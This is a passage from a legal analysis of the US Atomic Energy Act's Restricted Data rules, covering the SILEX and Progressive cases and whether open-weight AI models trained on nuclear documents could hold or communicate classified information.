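After the war, Congress considered a looser arrangement. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, introduced in December 1945, would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only the related technical information. But Quist recounts that nobody could find a workable line between the two. News of Soviet spying in early 1946 also led Congress to favor control over openness. The Act that passed that August covered both the basic science and the technical information.

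The 1954 Act, which is still in force, barely changed the definition of Restricted Data. It added weapon design to the existing coverage of weapon manufacture and use, and replaced "fissionable material" with "special nuclear material" and "power" with "energy". The more important change was to the test for declassification. The 1946 Act allowed the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then in charge, to release only what it could publish without "adversely affecting" national defence and security. Almost any useful fact might fail that test. The 1954 Act allowed the Commission to release anything that posed no "undue risk", so officials could accept a small risk in return for a benefit. It also required the Commission to keep reviewing what it held, and listed industrial progress and public understanding among the reasons for sharing information.

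Congress wanted private companies to build power reactors, and President Eisenhower had offered in December 1953 to share peaceful nuclear technology with other countries. Neither was possible while the whole subject stayed secret. In April 1955 the Commission began to issue permits that let companies see Restricted Data for civilian purposes. It also declassified a great deal of information, mostly basic science until the mid-1950s and mostly information with commercial uses over the following decade or so. In the 1970s and 1980s the government released much less about weapons and isotope separation, and it reconsidered its policy after the Cold War.

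The result of all this appears in the eCFR's *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, from the government's online edition of its regulations. It forms part of 10 CFR Part 1045, the Department of Energy's rule on classifying nuclear information. The rule lists what officials should presume to be Restricted Data and what they should presume to be unclassified. These are the main entries:

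| Subject | Presumed Restricted Data | Presumed unclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Detailed designs, specifications and vulnerabilities | Generic effects; the date, place and yield range of US tests |
| Materials | Properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, if mainly useful for weapons work | Properties of uranium, plutonium and most of their alloys under standard conditions |
| Production of nuclear material | Details of the critical steps or components | General descriptions and theory of operation |
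| Reactors | Features of military reactors that civilian ones do not need or share | Civilian power reactors and their fuel cycle, except enrichment technology |

Basic science is also unclassified, and so is reprocessing technology, as long as it doesn't reveal classified production rates or stocks. The IAEA treats reprocessing as a sensitive step, but much of the technology became public when governments were promoting civilian reprocessing, and export rules now do more than secrecy to limit its spread.

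The rule's open category for civilian reactors does not include enrichment. General descriptions of how an enrichment process works are still presumed unclassified, but details of the critical steps are presumed classified. Much engineering knowledge falls between the two. A classification officer would consult a detailed guide for such cases, and some of those guides are themselves classified. An engineer outside the government has no such guide and cannot tell from a document's subject alone whether its contents are classified.

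Formerly Restricted Data is a separate category and, despite its name, is still classified. It consists mainly of information about the military use of nuclear weapons, such as their yields and where they are deployed. The 1954 Act let the Commission and the Defense Department move this information out of Restricted Data so that soldiers could see it with an ordinary military clearance, and they also moved some design information. Secrecy News' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"* reports that Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked Congress in August 2011 for the power to move such information back. Congress agreed, and the U.S. Code (2019) directs the government to restore weapon design information to Restricted Data. A civilian reactor project is unlikely to come across Formerly Restricted Data, though a nonproliferation analyst might.

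### How officials decide

Part 1045 dates from the end of 1997, and the Department of Energy (2018) later rewrote it. The version in force in August 2026 gives most decisions about new information to the director of the department's Office of Classification. The director must find both that the information falls within the statutory definition and that its unauthorised release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk. The second condition is the Act's test for declassification, which the rule applies to the initial decision even though the statutory definition does not include it.

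The director considers seven questions when judging the risk. Four concern whether release would endanger American weapons, significantly help an adversary towards a nuclear capability, help terrorists, or damage foreign relations. Two concern whether it would benefit the public, through debate and economic growth, or government programmes, through lower costs or greater public acceptance. The remaining question is whether the information is already so widely known, or so obvious to an expert, that calling it secret would make the system look foolish. The rule assigns no weights to these questions, but it bars the director from classifying information if there is significant doubt about the need to do so. Officials also may not use classification to hide wrongdoing, spare anyone embarrassment or restrain competition.

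Under the eCFR's *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* and related information, the director can classify new information in a subject that the government has already declassified, unless that information "has been widely disseminated in the open literature". A new discovery about a civilian technology could therefore become secret if officials act before it spreads widely. Quist notes that officials had previously understood that declassified Restricted Data could not be reclassified.

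The exception for widely disseminated information is narrow. It covers new findings in an open subject, but not everything that is public. The rule also doesn't define "widely disseminated". A standard textbook surely qualifies, but a conference paper that a few dozen people have downloaded might not.

Leaked information remains classified. If a leak is authoritative or credible enough, the department will consider declassifying the information, but it doesn't have to. Someone who collects nuclear documents from the internet therefore can't assume that they are all unclassified, even those that have been on a public website for years.

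People with access to Restricted Data are the most likely to recognise a secret in such a collection, but the rule forbids them to confirm or expand on the accuracy or classification of anything in the open literature that they suspect is Restricted Data. This is sensible, because an expert's comment would tell readers which of many public claims are true. But a weapons laboratory scientist who spots a problem in a university's training data can't simply write to the university and name the page. The scientist also can't reuse the material at work until it has gone through a classification review.

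### Information from outside the government

Under the rule, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information as Restricted Data if people in the United States generated it privately and not under a government contract. They must make the decision in writing and can't delegate it. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, though the notice need not reveal any details. According to Secrecy News, the department adopted these limits after public interest groups criticised the idea of privately generated Restricted Data.

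The requirement is hard to reconcile with the doctrine that such information is born secret, because if the Act makes it Restricted Data from the moment it exists, the Secretary has nothing left to decide. Quist raises the same objection to the rule as a whole. He reads the Act as allowing officials to recognise that information falls within the definition and to decide whether to declassify it, but not to make it Restricted Data.

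The rule is unclear about whether information generated by a private person is classified from the start. The eCFR's *Introduction* to Part 1045 provides that new information within the definition of Restricted Data is "presumed classified" until the director decides. It also applies the rule to anyone who generates information that might be Restricted Data, with no exception for private people. Yet the section on private information refers to a power to classify it, which makes sense only if the information was not already classified.

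One way to reconcile the rule with the Act is to read the rule as a limit that the department has placed on itself. Private work within the definition would be Restricted Data in law, but the government would not act on that until the Secretary had signed. This reading fits the Act best, but it gives the author the least protection because a court could hold that the duty of secrecy existed all along. The rule could also be read as using the government's power to declassify to release all private information in advance, except what the Secretary singles out. This would protect the author much better, but no provision of the rule plainly declares such a release, and it would be surprising if the department had given up control of every privately invented weapon design without saying so. The first reading therefore seems more likely to succeed, though an author could still argue with some force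 that the government must follow its own procedure before it punishes anyone.

Some organisations that think of themselves as private may not benefit from the procedure, because Part 1045 defines "contractor" broadly enough to include grantees and licensees. A university that trains a model with a federal grant, or a utility with an NRC licence, might therefore find that the department does not treat its work as privately generated. The director or a trained classifier could then make the decision without the Secretary's signature or public notice.

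### Laser enrichment

The department first used the procedure in 2001, for SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers. The Australian company Silex Systems had been developing it since 1992, and in 1996 the American enrichment company USEC bought the right to evaluate and develop it. On 26 June 2001 the Federal Register (2001) published a notice that the Secretary had classified "certain elements of the SILEX process" as privately generated Restricted Data. The notice does not identify those elements.

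Secrecy News reported that this was the first time in more than twenty years that the government had used the Act to classify information from outside government. Officials explained that the process could help make uranium for weapons as well as for power plants. They described the classification as "non-adversarial", and the owners did not contest it.

The case confirms that the government believes it has this power and is willing to use it on a commercial technology. Another inventor working on laser enrichment would learn from the notice that some of the process was secret, but not which part. Part 1045 defines information as facts and knowledge, separate from the document that holds them, so the decision presumably covers the same facts if someone else discovers them independently. That person could hold Restricted Data and have no way to find out.

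SILEX doesn't resolve the conflict over when information becomes secret. Under the born-secret doctrine, the sensitive elements had been Restricted Data for some or all of the nine years between the start of the work and the announcement, but the notice describes a "decision to classify". Nobody had a reason to argue about the difference. The companies wanted to develop a technology that they could hardly have used in the United States without the government's approval, and secrecy was a condition of doing so. The arrangement was still in place in 2024, when an environmental assessment in the NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment LLC Classified Matter Protection* described a test facility for the process that would continue to hold classified material.

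In earlier disputes, private parties had mostly complied with the government's requests. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed, according to Quist. In the 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop private research on gas centrifuges, and they did, so neither case tested what happens when a private party refuses.

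### What the law punishes

The Act doesn't make it a crime to create Restricted Data. Quist points out that authors may find themselves forbidden to possess their own work for lack of a clearance, but the criminal provisions concern what people do with the information afterwards. The main offences are in the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* and the sections after it:

| Section of title 42 | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
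|---|---|---|---|
| 2274(a) | Communicating Restricted Data to anyone | Intent to injure the United States or secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life in prison; $100,000 fine |
| 2274(b) | The same | Reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure the United States or secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Ten years; $50,000 fine |
| 2275 | Acquiring Restricted Data | The same intent as in 2274(a) | Life in prison; $100,000 fine |
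| 2276 | Removing, altering or destroying certain documents and objects that contain Restricted Data | The same intent | Life in prison; $20,000 fine |
| 2277 | Disclosure to an unauthorised person by a current or former official, contractor or licensee, or by one of their employees | Knowing communication, with knowledge or reason to believe that the data is restricted and the recipient unauthorised | $12,500 fine |

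Both parts of section 2274 apply to anyone, whether or not they obtained the information lawfully, and also cover attempts and conspiracies. For a private person who publishes technical work in good faith, 2274(b) is the greater risk because it requires no intent to harm anyone. It requires only reason to believe that somebody "will" use the data for a harmful purpose or to a foreign nation's advantage, though suspecting that somebody might is not enough. The advantage can be to any foreign nation, even a friendly one, and a government warning would make it much harder for the author to deny having had reason to believe.

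Section 2274 also doesn't expressly require the person to know that the data is restricted, whereas section 2277 requires knowledge or reason to believe it. A court might well read a similar requirement into 2274, because a ten-year sentence for communicating a fact that nobody had identified as secret would raise serious questions of fairness. Until a court does, authors who mistakenly believe their work is unclassified must rely mainly on the defense that they had no reason to expect the harm.

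Acquiring Restricted Data is a crime under section 2275 only if the person intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. A researcher who accidentally downloads a leaked document while collecting training data lacks that intent. Section 2274 separately governs passing the document on.

Section 2277 targets insiders and does not require harm or an expectation of harm. The term "licensee" covers companies that the NRC licenses and their employees, so the section can apply to an engineer at a commercial power plant. It also applies to outsiders who conspire to communicate or receive the data. The low maximum fine may be misleading, because the Act leaves other laws in force, including those on espionage. The U.S. Code's *Receipt of Restricted Data* and its neighbouring sections give prosecutors ten years to bring charges for the offences in sections 2274 to 2276. According to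 a note in the U.S. Code, prosecutors also needed the Attorney General's express direction until Congress removed that condition in 1990.

The government can act before a disclosure happens. Section 2280 of the U.S. Code lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop anyone who, in the judgment of the Energy Department or the NRC, is about to violate the Act or a regulation under it. Those two agencies took over the Atomic Energy Commission's powers. For secrets, an injunction is more useful than a prosecution, since punishing a disclosure doesn't make the information secret again. But American courts distrust orders that stop publication in advance more than any other restriction on speech.

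### United States v. The Progressive

In 1979 the government used that power against *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, which had commissioned an article on the hydrogen bomb from Howard Morland, a freelance writer and former Air Force pilot. Morland wanted to show that the official secrets about the bomb were no longer secret and served mainly to keep the public out of debates on weapons policy. He had no security clearance, and worked out an account of how the bomb functions from public sources, visits to weapons plants, and interviews with scientists and officials.

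In February 1979 the magazine sent the draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials replied that it contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and in March the government sued in federal court in Wisconsin.

The government argued that publication would violate section 2274(b), because the editors now had reason to believe that the article would help other countries build hydrogen bombs. It said that some of the content had never been public. It also made a broader claim, that even if Morland had taken every fact from public documents, he could have created Restricted Data by selecting the right facts and fitting them together. This claim follows naturally from the born-secret doctrine, under which the result of Morland's reasoning was new data about weapon design, whatever his sources.

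*The Progressive* replied that the First Amendment protected the article, that anyone with patience could have assembled the same account, and that the Act was too vague and broad to justify censorship. Both sides brought in scientists, and Bethe, whose own article the Commission had cut in 1950, supported the government.

Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He accepted that much of the article came from public material, but found that it also contained important concepts he could not find in public sources, so he did not need to rely on the argument about combining public facts. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner by sparing it some false starts, though he did not think it would let someone build one in a basement.

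The main obstacle to an injunction was the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case because the papers dealt with past events, the government had not shown convincingly how they would harm national security, and no statute had specifically authorised it to stop their publication. Here he had section 2274, which he read as covering publication in a magazine and as clear enough for the case before him. He also weighed the damage to press freedom if he wrongly stopped the article against the risk that wrongly allowing it would contribute to a nuclear war, after which nobody would have any rights to protect.

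That comparison is less persuasive than it sounds because it gives great weight to the worst imaginable outcome, regardless of how likely the article was to cause it. By that reasoning, a judge could stop almost any publication about nuclear weapons. The finding that the article would save another country time is a better reason for the order, but the evidence for it came largely from statements kept secret from the public.

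The government's case then weakened. In May a researcher working for the defence found reports with similar information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials had declassified them by mistake. In June Warren still refused to lift the injunction. Meanwhile Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected documents about nuclear weapons, put much of the same information in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The appeals court heard arguments on 13 September. Three days later the *Madison Press Connection*, a local newspaper, printed Hansen's letter, and the next day the government dropped its case. The court dismissed the appeal as moot, *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue, and nobody was prosecuted.

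The injunction lasted almost six months, so the case shows that a judge may stop a private author from publishing nuclear information, at least for a while. Quist calls the case the only time the government has gone to court over Restricted Data against a private party that would not comply. But the injunction was a preliminary order by one district judge. It binds no other court, and the appeals court never decided whether Warren was right. Whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional when applied to private speech remains undecided.

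The case also predates Part 1045 by almost two decades, so it offers no guidance on whether enforcement requires the Secretary's written decision. A magazine in the same position today could argue that its article was not Restricted Data because the Secretary had never signed such a decision. That argument might delay enforcement only briefly, since the Secretary could sign one while the lawyers prepared the suit.

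The claim about combining public facts is the least settled. Part 1045 now includes procedures for classifying a compilation, which is a collection of items that reveals something the separate items do not. Those procedures guide the trained classifiers who review documents for the government. No court has decided whether the same principle can make a private person's arrangement of public facts secret, or whether it could apply when a language model arranges them.

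## Could a fine-tuned open model itself be Restricted Data?

Strictly speaking, a model cannot be Restricted Data, because Restricted Data is information and a model is a file. But a model can contain Restricted Data, and the law would then treat it much like a classified report. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that this could happen to an open-weight model even if its developer had never seen a classified document. The Atomic Energy Act is broad enough to support their argument. Whether the government could enforce the Act against such a developer is much less certain and depends heavily on the material used to train the model.

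### The argument from Princeton

Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson, AI and law researchers at Princeton University, first consider a model's outputs. The Act covers weapons information no matter who produces it, so a model that gives instructions for a nuclear bomb may communicate Restricted Data even if it assembled them from public sources. Their main precedent is the *Progressive* case of 1979, in which a judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. They also cite John Aristotle Phillips, who used public information to design an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 as a Princeton undergraduate. By their account, the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. They expected the risk to grow as models approached the ability of a physics undergraduate, which today's best models have passed.

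If training has stored nuclear secrets in an open-weight model in a form that the public can retrieve, the model, or perhaps only the weights that hold the secrets, may be "born secret" from that moment. For a hosted model, only the outputs might be secret, because its owner can put a filter between the model and the user, whereas nobody can impose a filter on a downloaded copy.

The last part of the argument concerns the developer's state of mind. AI companies often warn publicly about nuclear risks. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that models had come substantially closer to posing real chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Zhang and Henderson think the government could use such statements to show that a developer had reason to believe its model would cause injury, which is part of the offence of communicating Restricted Data.

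### When a file contains a secret

Part 1045, the Department of Energy's classification rule, supports the idea that weights could be classified. The rule, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), distinguishes information from matter and counts electronic data in any form as matter. Matter is classified if it "contains or reveals" classified information. A file of weights is matter, so its status depends on whether someone can extract classified information from it.

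The criminal law may reach further. The offence in the U.S. Code covers communicating any of a long list of things "involving or incorporating Restricted Data". The list includes "model", though Congress wrote it in 1954 and presumably meant a physical one. "Involving" is broader than "contains or reveals", so a prosecutor could argue that weights trained on a secret document involve the secret even if nobody has managed to make the model repeat it.

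Zhang and Henderson propose a more sensible test, which is whether the public can retrieve the information. But retrieval is a matter of degree. A model might give the right answer once in a hundred attempts, or only after more training, or only to someone who already knows most of it. Neither the Act nor the rule sets a threshold. The rule does give developers some help, because even at Confidential, the lowest classification level, an official must be able to identify or describe the risk from disclosure. A general suspicion that a model contains too much sensitive information should therefore not be enough.

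Classifying only the weights that hold the secret would rarely work, because training spreads what a model learns across its weights. An adapter is the exception because it is a separate file and its maker knows what went into it. Officials could restrict the adapter and leave the base model alone, but not after the maker had merged the adapter into the base model, as Hwang and colleagues did with Gemma.

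If a model's weights contain a secret, they would be classified matter even on the company's own server. Hosted and open models differ in when the developer communicates the secret, which is the act section 2274 punishes. A company that hosts a model can use a filter to avoid communicating the secret, but the filter protects the company only as far as it works, and Zhang and Henderson describe such protections as fairly porous. The developer of an open model communicates the secret by uploading the weights. A user who later extracts it on a private machine receives nothing from another person at that moment, but may commit an offence by passing the answer on.

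### What the government would have to prove

Zhang and Henderson see "a high chance" of liability for answers that combine public sources. The *Progressive* case does not justify that much confidence, because Judge Warren's ruling did not depend on the theory that a new combination of public facts can be secret, and his order binds no other court.

The argument also leaves out the written decision that the Energy Secretary or the deputy must make before privately generated information can be classified. No such decision about an AI model is known. One could exist without outsiders recognising it, because the public notice can be vague and, under the Code of Federal Regulations, must protect the private party's interests as well as national security. A developer without government contracts, grants or licences would have a strong objection to any prosecution brought without such a decision.

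If several downloadable models already give the same answer, that should count against classifying the next one, because officials have to weigh how widely known a fact is. The legal risk is therefore greatest for the first model to reveal it.

The required state of mind is harder to prove than Zhang and Henderson suggest. They read Judge Warren as inferring from the danger of the article itself that the editors had reason to believe it would do harm. But he was deciding whether to pause publication, not whether to convict anyone, and officials had already warned the editors about that article. A company's statement that future models might be dangerous concerns no particular data, while the offence requires reason to believe that "such data will be utilized" to do harm. A warning would be much stronger evidence if the company's own testers had found a specific dangerous answer and the company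 had released the model anyway. If general warnings were enough, companies would stop publishing them, which would make everyone less safe.

Prosecutors have a better argument, which Zhang and Henderson do not pursue. The U.S. Code also covers disclosing the data with reason to believe that it will be used "to secure an advantage to any foreign nation". A developer who knew that an adapter held restricted enrichment details could plausibly deny expecting an attack on the United States, but would find it much harder to deny expecting a foreign enrichment programme to benefit, since anyone in the world can download an open-weight model.

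The government might still want to avoid a trial. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that proving the disclosure of a secret in court can expose more of it, so officials often deal with leaks quietly. For an AI model, that would mean a letter asking the developer to hold back the release, possibly with a subpoena to examine the outputs. The letter would also give the developer reason to believe that the information was dangerous. If the developer refused, the Attorney General could ask for an injunction. The government would have to do all of this before the upload, because no court order can recall the copies afterwards.

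### Free speech and model weights

An injunction against a model would raise the question the *Progressive* case left open, whether the First Amendment allows the government to stop private nuclear speech in advance. A court would first have to decide whether model weights are speech at all. Mark and Scher, who want the law to be able to restrain dangerous AI, think weights probably are not. The algorithms used in training are likely to be protected because people write, read and discuss them, but nobody discusses a model's weights one by one. In Mark and Scher's view, weights are instructions to a machine, like object code, the strings of ones and zeros that a processor executes.

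Mark and Scher base this comparison on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who devised an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish it, even as a scientific paper. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, protected source code, the form in which programmers write, because cryptographers use it to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. In a footnote, the court expressed no opinion on object code, since Snuffle did not involve any and the court had no evidence about how people might use it expressively. Mark and Scher misread the decision when they write that the court declined to protect object code.

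The ruling was also narrow in other ways. Two of the three judges struck down the licensing rules because officials had unlimited discretion, applications sent on to the President had no deadline, and rejected applicants could not go to court. They added, "We do not hold that all software is expressive." The dissenting judge, T.G. Nelson, thought that even source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption device, and that exporting it was closer to conduct than to speech. In his view, Bernstein could not challenge the rules as a whole, though he might object to how officials had applied them to him.

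The decision is not a precedent today because the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case, which set the judges' opinion aside. Mark and Scher instead attribute this to the government withdrawing the case. In 2002, government lawyers wrote in *Defs.' Opposition to Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment* that the appellate decision "no longer exists".

The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a firmer guide. It binds federal courts in four states, including Tennessee, where Oak Ridge National Laboratory is. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. Officials let him export a printed chapter containing such code but required a licence for the electronic version. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, even though the code also has a practical function. Judges should consider that function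 when deciding whether the government has a good enough reason for the restriction. The government must show that the harm is real and that the restriction would reduce it. The court accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, but sent the case back without deciding whether it did here.

Neither case settles the status of weights. The Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. No one can read weights this way, which favours the government. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and a developer could bring evidence of this. Mark and Scher may well be right that a court would refuse protection, but precedent supports them less than they claim.

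For nuclear secrets, the comparison with object code may not help the government much. Officials in the encryption cases wanted to control what software did, but under the Atomic Energy Act they would object to a model because of what people could learn from it. The Ninth Circuit panel distinguished controlling encryption products from trying to stop the flow of scientific ideas, and thought the latter struck at the core of the First Amendment. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a model's outputs as its user's speech, even when they contain instructions for a biological weapon. The government could still restrict such speech, but it would need a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule.

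How hard it would be to defend a ban in court depends on the kind of ban. A court order against publication is a classic prior restraint, so the government must show that publication will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. An administrative restraint, such as a licence for releasing models, is easier to defend if it has clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and if the government must justify any refusal. Mark and Scher think an approval system for AI models could meet these conditions. But the Atomic Energy Act relies on injunctions, so a government that used it against a model would face the harder test. Part 1045 does not provide a licensing system that meets the conditions either, because it sets no firm deadline for deciding whether a private developer may publish.

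Mark and Scher find some support for restrictions in later cases. An engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software argued that code is speech, but in 2008 a federal court in Arizona refused to dismiss the charges. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups even peaceful skills, without requiring proof that an attack was near. The second case is a weaker parallel than they suggest, because it concerned direct help to named groups rather than publication to the world.

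Congress would probably have to act before any agency could require approval for open-weight models in general. Mark and Scher explain that the Supreme Court now expects clear authority from Congress for rules of great economic or political importance, and that since 2024 judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of its own powers. The Atomic Energy Act gives clear authority over nuclear secrets. It could support an order against one model that reveals them, but probably not a ban on open weights on the grounds that some might reveal them. A court would also decide for itself, without deferring to the department, whether weights "incorporate" Restricted Data.

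### Four cases

The law applies separately to the training data, the weights and the outputs. The table shows the likely legal status of four adapters, assuming a private developer made them without government money or a nuclear licence.

| Source of the adapter's knowledge | Training data | Weights | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reactor documents | Presumed unclassified | Very unlikely to contain Restricted Data | Low risk on reactor subjects |
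| Public papers on enrichment | Mostly open, with possible exceptions | Depends on the papers and on what the model can repeat | Real risk in production details |
| Public facts that the model combines in a new way | Open | Probably not restricted just because the model can reason | Could be Restricted Data; undecided |
| Leaked classified text | Still classified | Classified if users can retrieve the secrets, and perhaps even if they cannot | Classified if they repeat or restate the secrets |

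Most published projects resemble the reactor adapter. Handbooks and exam questions published by the government are about as safe as training data can be. The Code of Federal Regulations generally presumes that civilian reactor information is unclassified, but not always, so a startling new result about reactors would need some thought. An adapter trained on government handbooks and exam questions should add no secrets to the base model. It might weaken the base model's refusals, so that the combined system answers a weapons question that the original declined. But the knowledge would then come from weights that another developer had already published, and the adapter's maker would have revealed little that a determined user could not already get.

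Enrichment is different because the presumption for civilian reactors doesn't cover it. Public papers on enrichment can contain general theory or details of critical steps, and publication abroad doesn't settle whether those details are restricted. Information about other countries' nuclear programmes can be Restricted Data, since the rule has a special category for such information after officials have moved it out of Restricted Data. If one of the papers contains a restricted detail, the adapter's status depends on whether users can extract that detail from it. They probably can if many papers repeat the specification, but may not be able to if it appears only once in thousands of pages.

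The outputs of an enrichment adapter are harder to judge than its training data. If a user asks about a step that the papers skip, the model may give a plausible guess. Most guesses will be wrong, but a correct one could be a secret that no public source contains. Neither the developer nor most users could tell which guesses were correct. The Act's definition of Restricted Data does not require data to be true, though a false detail would seldom pose the undue risk that the rule requires for classification.

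An adapter trained on open data that combines public facts in a new way comes closest to the *Progressive* case. If the ability to work out a secret were enough to make the weights classified, any very capable general model would be classified too, even one with no nuclear training. So would a physics textbook, if a reader as able as Phillips could work out the secret from it. A court would probably want evidence that the model produces the secret readily, without a skilled user supplying most of the reasoning. The case for classifying the weights is weaker still if the model found the facts through retrieval or a web search, because the facts then came from outside the model.

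A model's answer is Restricted Data if it falls within the definition, however the model reached it. But the information would be new and privately generated, so the developer or user could insist on the Secretary's written decision. Zhang and Henderson identify systems that carry out research on their own as one of two areas where the government most needs to test models, because nobody knows at what point combining facts creates a secret. The first person to see the result may be a user with no idea that it is sensitive. Keeping the result private would not count as communicating it, but posting it after a warning from the government could be a crime.

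The government's case is strongest when a developer trains a model on leaked classified text. The information did not originate with the developer, so the Secretary need not sign anything, and neither leaking nor rewriting the text declassifies it. Under the rule's definition of a source document, a new document that paraphrases, restates or puts classified information into a new form must carry over the classification. A developer who asked another model to turn a leaked report into questions and answers, as Gemini did with public handbooks for Gemma, would have created more classified matter. An adapter that could reproduce the report's secrets would be classified too. Even if nobody could extract them, the criminal statute might still cover the adapter, because it uses the broader word "involving".

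The developer's knowledge matters a great deal. Someone who accidentally scraped one leaked page from the internet has probably committed no offence by having it, but a developer who recognised the page and trained on it anyway is in serious legal trouble, and not only under the Atomic Energy Act. Mark and Scher note that prosecutors often prefer espionage law even when a leak includes Restricted Data. In 2008 they used it against Ben-Ami Kadish, an American who had passed nuclear weapons documents to an Israeli agent. In a more recent case that did not involve Restricted Data, Jack Teixeira pleaded guilty to keeping and sharing secret defence documents, which shows that keeping them can be part of the crime. An employee of a nuclear plant faces a further risk, because the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* can apply to such insiders even if they expected no harm.

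### How a developer could find out

A developer can usually rely on the public rules in the reactor case, but nobody outside the government can give a reliable answer for the other cases. A testing team can check whether a model produces fluent text about enrichment, but not whether a number in that text matches a classified one. A physicist with access to Restricted Data might recognise a match but would not be allowed to say so.

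Anyone may write to the director of the Department of Energy's Office of Classification with questions about its policies. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the director tries to reply within 60 days, and nobody may face retribution for asking. Writing is a sensible first step, but the office has no duty to test a developer's model. The developer should describe the problem in general terms and ask how to send the details, because quoting the worrying output could itself spread a secret.

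A proper check requires cleared testers who can compare a model's answers with classified information. A national security memorandum of October 2024 required the department to build this capability within 120 days, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration, its nuclear weapons and nonproliferation agency. The plan included automated tests and questioning by human experts, on both classified and unclassified systems, with some tests using Restricted Data. It also called for secure ways to transfer models, including open-weight models, to the test facilities.

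The memorandum carried out an instruction in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Revoking the order did not automatically cancel the memorandum, which was a separate document, but it is unclear whether its instructions still apply. Some government testing has continued, including the agency's work with Anthropic on a classifier for nuclear conversations. The White House's 2026 voluntary review of new models reportedly excludes open-weight models. If so, a small developer has no obvious place to get an enrichment adapter reviewed.

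The government can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's help, but by then everyone else can download it too. Reporting the result is also difficult, because telling an uncleared developer which answer is classified would confirm that the answer is correct. The testers could ask the developer to withhold the model without explaining why, much as the public notice about SILEX, the laser enrichment process, did not identify the secret parts. Even if the testers found no classified information, their result would cover only the questions they asked, and anyone could later train the model further.

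Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds for when a model raises these questions and set up a clear process for testing. They argue that informal conversations may work for a few large companies, but not for the smaller ones that will reach the same point later. They also doubt whether restricting information is the right tool if ordinary people can use a model to reconstruct secrets, and suggest that the government may do better to focus on later steps towards a weapon.

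### Could states step in?

Federal law might block a state that tried to fill this gap. Under the Constitution, federal law preempts, or overrides, conflicting state law, and sometimes it bars states from regulating a subject at all. Zhang and Henderson apply this doctrine to SB-1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. It would have made developers of the largest models liable for mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons if a model had supplied information that was not already public. The Restricted Data provisions exist to prevent a similar harm from nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson add that the Atomic Energy Act has no savings clause, a provision that preserves state law, so the federal government may already have exclusive authority over nuclear information.

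This is plausible for secrecy but too broad for everything connected with nuclear harm. The Act lets states regulate nuclear activities for purposes other than protection against radiation. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that the federal government controls nuclear safety, but it allowed California to block new reactors on economic grounds. In 1984 it allowed a jury to award punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination, even though federal rules governed the plant's safety. Neither case concerned information, but the second suggests that a state law making developers pay for harm is more likely to be upheld than one requiring state approval before release.

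State officials running an approval system also could not judge whether a model revealed Restricted Data without access to the secrets, which only the federal government can grant. Preemption under the Atomic Energy Act would affect only the nuclear part of a law like SB-1047, because the Act does not cover chemical or biological weapons. Congress considered broader preemption in 2025, when an early version of the budget bill would have blocked state regulation of AI for ten years, but it dropped the provision.

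## Which unclassified or classified nuclear documents may a model be trained on?

Developers may train a model on almost anything in the public nuclear collections, and on company reports if the owner agrees. Only people with the right authorisation and suitable computers may use controlled or classified documents, and a model trained on them may need the same protection as the documents. Officials wrote these rules for paper files and office computers, so developers have to work out for themselves how limits on reading, copying and sharing apply to training.

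| Material | Whom the rules bind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Company-proprietary reports | Anyone who receives them under a contract or steals them | Damages; usually ten years in prison for stealing a trade secret |
| Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI) | Anyone who has access to it or tries to get it, with or without permission | $337,966 per violation; two years in prison |
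| Safeguards Information | Anyone who produces, receives or acquires it | NRC fines; two years in prison |
| Naval propulsion information | Depends on the document | Depends on whether the document is classified, UCNI or export-controlled |

The two-year terms apply to wilful violations. They rise to 20 years if the offender intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

### Public collections and company reports

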